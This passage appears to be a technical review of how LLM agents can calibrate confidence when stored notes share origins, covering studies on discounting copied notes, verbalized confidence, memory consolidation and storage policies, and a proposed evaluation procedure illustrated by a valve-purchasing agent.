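The models that discounted correctly in the preregistered test had the relevant numbers in the prompt and reasoned before they answered. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol used a low reasoning setting, while Haiku and Luna ran without one. In a follow-up run, Shao and colleagues told the models to answer without showing their working. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 15, and its answers matched the exact posterior in 75 of 998 cases, down from 375. Haiku could evidently do some of the calculation in writing that it couldn't do in a single step.

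Reasoning isn't enough if nothing prompts the model to look for shared origins. In the medical test, GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting still gave the second paper credit until the prompt told it how to combine papers. Small models often failed even with that instruction. Larger models may also discount better for reasons unrelated to their reasoning setting, and none of these experiments compared one model with reasoning on and off, keeping everything else the same.

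Developers can also correct for shared origins outside the model. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each false claim appeared eleven times. Software grouped the copies and showed the model judging the claims one report from each group, so the model no longer had to discount the copies itself. All four models then accepted fewer of the copied false claims, by 10 to 24 percentage points, while their acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points.

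The researchers also ran their copy detectors on 15,084 real articles with claims inserted. Without filtering, phi4 accepted between 0.57 and 0.67 of the false claims. With filtering, that share fell to 0.09 for copies and 0.14 for rewrites. Filtering helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, because it usually accepted a claim after a single report.

For yes-or-no claims, software could calculate the posterior probability from the notes and their links, so the model would only have to decide what each note reports. The arithmetic would then be reliable whichever model is used. But the software would need good estimates of how reliable the notes are and how much they depend on each other, and the model might ignore the result.

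No experiment has compared the three remedies on the same notes. A decisive experiment would use claims whose truth the researchers know and the models can't guess. The notes would include copies, fresh readings and notes from separate origins, and some of the links between them would be missing or wrong. Each model would answer from the notes alone, from the notes plus an instruction, after training on other kinds of documents, and with a posterior calculated by software. The software would have to estimate reliability and dependence from a separate sample, as a deployed agent would. Every answer would receive a Brier score.

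Such a test also needs enough claims to detect an improvement. Suppose a model counts three agreeing notes with reliability 0.65 as independent, and an instruction makes it count them as one. If the notes are copies, the instruction improves the average Brier score by 0.046, and a test with about 150 claims would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. If they are fresh readings with a dependence of 0.3, the gain is 0.007, and the test would need about 5,900 claims. Much of the noise in the scores comes from whether individual claims happen to be true. Researchers can remove it by inventing cases with a known exact posterior, as Shao and colleagues did for $99.45 across the four commercial models.

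## Do the corrections make an agent's confidence more accurate?

An agent can correctly discount agreement among notes from the same source and still be badly calibrated, because every formula needs a figure for how reliable a single note is. Shao and colleagues told their models that each note was right 65 per cent of the time. An agent in real use isn't given that figure, and the easiest substitute is its own confidence, which may be inaccurate.

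### Four numbers that people call confidence

An agent's confidence can be a number or a word such as "probably" that the model writes. It can also be the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, the share of repeated answers that agree, or a score that the software stores with a note. Any of these can be used to estimate a note's reliability if it is calibrated.

A calibrated confidence can still give the wrong result if software treats it as a reliability. Suppose rumours of a certain kind are true one time in five, and a newsletter's report multiplies the odds by four. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the agent stores a confidence of 0.5. It then reads a separate price list that is equally strong evidence, judges it alone from the same prior, and stores 0.5 again. Together the two documents justify odds of 4:1, or 0.8. But if the software treats each 0.5 as a reliability,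 neither note shifts the odds, and the posterior stays at 0.2. A stored confidence already contains the prior, so the note should also record that prior.

A single number also combines doubt about what the source says with doubt about whether it is true. Three agreeing readings with a dependence of 0.3 make the agent 98.5 per cent sure what the newsletter says, but only 74 per cent sure that it is true. *DualStake* (2026) describes a way to train agents that research a question over many searches. The agents learn to report their confidence in the evidence separately from their confidence in the answer. Recording both numbers in each note would come closer to providing what the formula for shared sources needs.

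### How well the numbers match the truth

A model's stated confidence can be far from its accuracy when it answers from retrieved text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four small open models three Wikipedia passages per question and asked for an answer and a confidence. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Across four question sets, the average gap was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. A model that always states 0.9 and is right half the time has a gap of 0.4. Confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were right. A right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one only 55 to 68 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

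In a controlled version, two of the models received a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the gap grew by about a third, but the models stayed about as confident. When the extra passages were off-topic or only loosely related, average confidence rose, although those passages contained nothing that helped. An agent that retrieves a note and two copies of it is in a similar position, because it has more text but no more evidence.

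Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap by training models on about 2,000 examples to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on what they had already learned when passages conflict. Relying on prior knowledge suits general-knowledge questions, but a purchasing agent with conflicting notes about a valve probably has no prior knowledge of that valve.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how confident a small model was in its wrong answers, with and without tools. With web search, its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.88 to 0.95 on one question set and from 0.86 to 0.97 on another. When the model could run code on competition mathematics problems, that confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.87. Retrieved text can therefore make a model more confident in a mistake, but these figures don't show that calibration got worse overall, because search also raised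 the share of right answers on the first set from 15.5 to 43.1 per cent.

Training also helped. A simple reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, so a right answer and a wrong answer earn the same if both are given with zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues changed the reward so that any right answer earns more than any wrong one, and reduced the calibration gap by up to 68 per cent.

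In tasks with many steps, accurate confidence in each step doesn't determine how reliable the whole task is. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and is correctly 90 per cent sure of each. All ten are right 35 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, but 90 per cent of the time if the errors all fall in the same runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were linked. The agents' own confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

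*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes how one shaky choice at the start can lead an agent to high confidence in a completely wrong result, and proposes estimating confidence from the record of the whole run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and all three overstated the success rate. The estimates were still useful for ranking, but developers would have to recalibrate them before treating them as probabilities.

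Software can calculate a confidence from a model's word probabilities instead of using the confidence the model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model starts to write a confidence beginning with "0." and the software reads the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85 and 9 as 0.95. If 8 has a probability of 0.6 and 9 has 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.89.

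The probability of the answer's own words is a cruder measure, because it also depends on how the model phrases the answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports Brier scores for a small model on multiple-choice science questions. The average probability of the answer's words scored 0.427. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "True", scored 0.360. Both are worse than the 0.25 that always saying 0.5 would have scored. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the same kind of self-check barely narrowed the calibration gap, from 0.357 to 0.340, while training the model to state its confidence reduced it to 0.036.

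The two studies of word probabilities gave the model no documents to read, so they don't show how those probabilities change when an agent answers from its notes. Models tend to give a high probability to wording that already appears in their context, so three copies of a claim could raise its probability through repetition alone.

Repeated answers from one system, like notes from one source, can agree and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers and searches the literature only when they differ. On one set of exam questions, the first eight answers were unanimous 746 times, and they were wrong in 100 of those cases. An agent that used the share of agreeing answers as its confidence would report 1.00 in all 746 cases, when the accurate figure was 0.87. On a much harder set, 79 per cent of the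 unanimous answers were wrong.

Wang, Wang and Yang then had the system look for evidence against each unanimous verdict and answer again. Depending on the question set, the system changed 14 to 26.5 per cent of its answers when the verdict was wrong, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 per cent when it was right. A purchasing agent could likewise search for signs that the valve will stay in production, which can bring in evidence from a new source.

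Scores stored with notes mostly don't measure how likely the notes are to be true. Liao and colleagues describe BeliefMem's scores as a means of ranking, not as calibrated probabilities. A search engine's relevance score reflects how well a passage matches the question. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, tried to turn relevance scores into a guarantee by setting a cut-off that passages from the right source should pass 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee depends on the search finding the right source. On two sets of financial questions, the search often missed it, and only 61 and 76 per cent of questions had any passage above the cut-off. Removing the passages below the cut-off made the answers worse. Even if the guarantee held, it would only show that a passage came from the right document,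 which may itself be wrong.

### Hedges that disappear in storage

An agent's notes can overstate the evidence before anyone combines them. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that memory products that extract facts from conversations tend to rewrite hedged remarks as firm statements. Storing the remarks word for word preserved the hedges. Agents that later read the notes responded mainly to how firmly they were phrased, and much less to their source. An instruction to preserve hedges during extraction partly helped.

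Suppose a colleague says that the supplier may be dropping the valve, and remarks like this are right 65 per cent of the time. The memory stores "the supplier is dropping the valve", and the agent treats this note as 90 per cent reliable. If the agent later holds three copies of the note and counts each as separate evidence, its confidence is 0.999 and its average Brier score is 0.349. Counting the original remark once lowers its confidence to 0.9 and improves its score to 0.290, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. If it used the correct reliability of 65 per cent, its score would be 0.228, so counting the remark once removes only about half of the avoidable error.

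The two mistakes can also cancel out. If the agent estimates that such notes are only 55 per cent reliable, counting three copies as separate evidence gives it a confidence of 0.646, which is almost exactly right. Counting the origin once gives 0.55 and a slightly worse score. A developer who fixes the counting but not the reliability estimate can therefore make the agent less accurate.

A developer could instead have an agent deliberately include hedges in its notes. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model answer a question 20 times, estimates its confidence from the size of the largest group of answers with the same meaning, and rewrites the answer with hedging phrases of matching strength. The agent should also store the numerical estimate, because a later reader would otherwise have to guess what probability "probably" stood for.

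### Gains that standard tests miss

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory called Nous that stores probabilities instead of facts. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as Anna's employer, Nous keeps a probability for every value it has seen. When a new observation arrives, it multiplies the probability of the reported value by the observation's reliability and shares the rest of the likelihood among the other values. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

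Singh compared Nous with a version that keeps only the latest value, using 385 questions from LoCoMo, a standard test of memory for long conversations. A language model judge accepted 69.6 per cent of the answers from Nous and 72.5 per cent of those from the simpler version. On a stricter measure of word overlap, they scored about the same, at 36.8 and 36.3 respectively. Singh's explanation is that few of the questions involve conflicting reports of different quality, so the latest statement is usually right.

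The test also could not measure improvements in confidence, because LoCoMo scores only the answers. A memory that raises its probability for the right answer from 0.55 to 0.95 gives the same answer, so its score does not change. Most of the memory experiments described so far have the same limitation.

Nous's Bayesian updating did better than keeping the latest value once it had information about reliability. In a simulation where every observation had the same reliability, Nous predicted the current value 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for keeping the latest value. When the reliabilities matched the true accuracy of the sources, Nous scored 100 per cent and keeping the latest value scored 74.3. Singh then had a language model estimate reliability from wording, so that "I think" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. In invented histories where firmly worded statements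 were usually true, Nous scored 100 per cent, compared with 67 for keeping the latest value and 90 for a model that read all the original statements. In a set where the truth was hedged and the falsehood firmly stated, Nous scored zero.

This kind of memory relies on words that consolidation tends to remove. If an agent first rewrites its notes as flat statements, they all look equally reliable, and in that situation updating did no better than keeping the latest note.

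Nous also treats every observation as separate evidence, whatever its origin. Singh added a limit on how much trust an observation can receive, based on its source. With sources rated 0.2, even 50 false observations could not overturn a belief that four trusted ones had established. This is because a report with a reliability of 0.2 divides the odds of its claim by four if there are two possible values, so each repetition counts against the claim. Above a rating of about 0.55, the protection failed because repetitions again strengthened the claim. The limit also reduced accuracy from 100 to 54 per cent when true corrections came from a source rated 0.3.

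### When the agent has to guess the error rates

In practice, no agent knows the exact error rates of its sources and notes. Shao and colleagues ran an exploratory test in which they withheld those rates and described the dependence only in words, such as "moderate" or "high". Opus and Sol had matched the exact posterior in all 998 cases when given the rates, but without them Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435.

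In 276 of the cases, the evidence for and against the claim cancels out, so the right answer is the prior. In the other 722, Opus gave the exact answer about 43 times and Sol about 159 times.

The drop affects calibration less than these counts suggest. Shao and colleagues scored the answers against a posterior that depends on numbers the models hadn't seen, so no method of reasoning could have matched it reliably. The models' typical answers were still close. For three agreeing notes with a dependence of 0.6, the exact confidence is 0.688, and the weights the models gave the notes correspond to 0.699 for Opus and 0.682 for Sol. An error of that size adds about 0.0001 to the Brier score.

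Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse. It gave three agreeing notes nearly the same weight whether the prompt called the dependence moderate or high. Its confidence would be about 0.80 in both cases, but the correct values are 0.74 for moderate dependence and 0.69 for high. The task was easier than a real agent's because the prompt correctly described the dependence and stated the reliability. Shao and colleagues list the combination of unknown dependence and faulty records of origin as one of the problems still to test.

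### Deciding what to store

An agent can also deal with dependence earlier by not storing a claim as a lasting note until it has independent support. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, tested this with a policy called GovMem. It groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, looks for counterevidence, then stores the proposed note, rejects it or sends it to a person. Their main measure is false promotion, the share of automatically stored notes that the agent should not have stored.

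On synthetic data, storing whatever was repeated led to a false promotion rate of 0.597. GovMem cut that rate to 0.040 while storing 96 per cent of the good notes, and sent 15 per cent of all candidates to a person. Qi and colleagues built the data around the signals that GovMem looks for, so the benchmark suited it.

They then had people label 120 candidate notes from their own project's records:

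| Policy | False promotion | Good notes stored automatically | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store whatever is repeated | 0.442 | 100% | 0% |
| Count distinct sources and check scope | 0.371 | 98.5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.097 | 97% | 37.5% |
| Send everything correlated to a person | 0.033 | 88% | 49% |
| GovMem | 0.032 | 45% | 69% |

A simple rule that sent every correlated note to a person was as safe as GovMem and needed less human work. On the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues held out during development, one of the nine notes GovMem stored was bad, a false promotion rate of 0.111. With so few notes, the true rate could be much lower or higher.

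For a harder test, Qi and colleagues took 133 candidate notes from the public records of two coding agents. Reviewers judged none of them safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed a check for verification, but the supposed proof was usually standard test output, warnings or the agent's own account of its debugging. The result doesn't show how often coding agents produce good notes, because the researchers had picked candidates that looked suspicious or borderline. The judgments were also difficult, and the two reviewers initially gave the same label to only 59 per cent of the candidates.

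The origin of a note's support was related to whether the note was safe. In a subset of 83 candidates from the project's own records, people judged 7 of the 46 with independent support to be unsafe, compared with 31 of the 37 whose support was copied, shared, untrustworthy or of unknown origin. But GovMem decides which notes to store and doesn't give the agent a probability for those that pass, so its results can't show whether the agent's confidence became more accurate.

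### A procedure and the test it needs

The pieces fit together into a procedure that an agent's developer could build now:

1. Record the parents of each note as the agent writes it, along with the original wording and any hedge. Software can log everything in the context window, but only the model can mark which texts support the claim, and it may leave some out.
2. When the agent retrieves notes on a claim, follow the links back and group the notes by origin. This fails if two documents repeat the same unseen press release, and merged notes may belong to several groups at once.
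3. Separate copies from fresh readings, and leave out the copies. If the old note was in the context window while the agent reread the document, the supposedly fresh reading may be partly a copy.
4. Estimate reliability and dependence from labelled items, meaning claims whose truth is now known, with several fresh readings of each document. Figures from a small sample will be rough, and easily checked claims may not resemble the others.
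5. Compute the posterior for each origin and combine the origins. The answer will be too high if the model repeats its own misreadings and the estimates don't reflect that. A language model that receives the result may also ignore it.
6. Compare the Brier scores of the corrected and uncorrected confidence on labelled items that played no part in step 4.

Suppose an agent retrieves four notes saying that a valve is being discontinued: a first reading of a newsletter, an answer the agent wrote from that reading and saved, a second reading of the newsletter, and a record of a phone call to the supplier. Each kind of note is 65 per cent reliable, and readings of the same newsletter have a dependence of 0.3. The full procedure drops the saved answer, multiplies the odds by 2.57 for the two readings and by 1.86 for the phone call, and gives a confidence of 0.827. Counting all four notes as independent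 gives 0.922, while counting each origin once gives 0.775. An agent that needs to be 80 per cent sure before it cancels an order would cancel under the full procedure, but not if it counted each origin once.

The comparison in step 6 doesn't require knowing the exact posterior. Shao and colleagues show that the average difference in Brier score between two answers to the same question estimates how much closer one is to that posterior. They recommend adopting a correction only if the gain clearly exceeds a margin set by its extra cost. They also advise repeating the test whenever the model or prompt changes, and at regular intervals, since a company may update a model without notice.

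The test claims can also share sources. Detecting a gain of 0.046 takes about 150 independent claims. If 150 claims come from only ten newsletters, and results for claims from the same newsletter correlate at 0.3, they provide about as much information as 29 independent claims. The developer would need to add newsletters rather than take more claims from the same ten.

A fair test would also separate the effect of discounting shared origins from the effect of recalibrating reliabilities. One version of the agent would keep its raw confidence, a second would use recalibrated reliabilities but count every note in full, and a third would also discount notes that share an origin. If the test compared only the first and third, gains from recalibration alone could be mistaken for gains from the discount.

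The missing evidence is a field test of this kind on an agent in ordinary use, whose records have gaps and whose claims prove true or false over the following months. Qi and colleagues prepared 35 tasks to measure whether false notes change an agent's later judgments, but have not run them. A developer could start by computing the corrected confidence in the background and scoring it later, without showing it to the agent. That would measure calibration cleanly, but it would miss one likely benefit, which is that an agent might phone the supplier to check if it learned that its three notes were worth little more than one.
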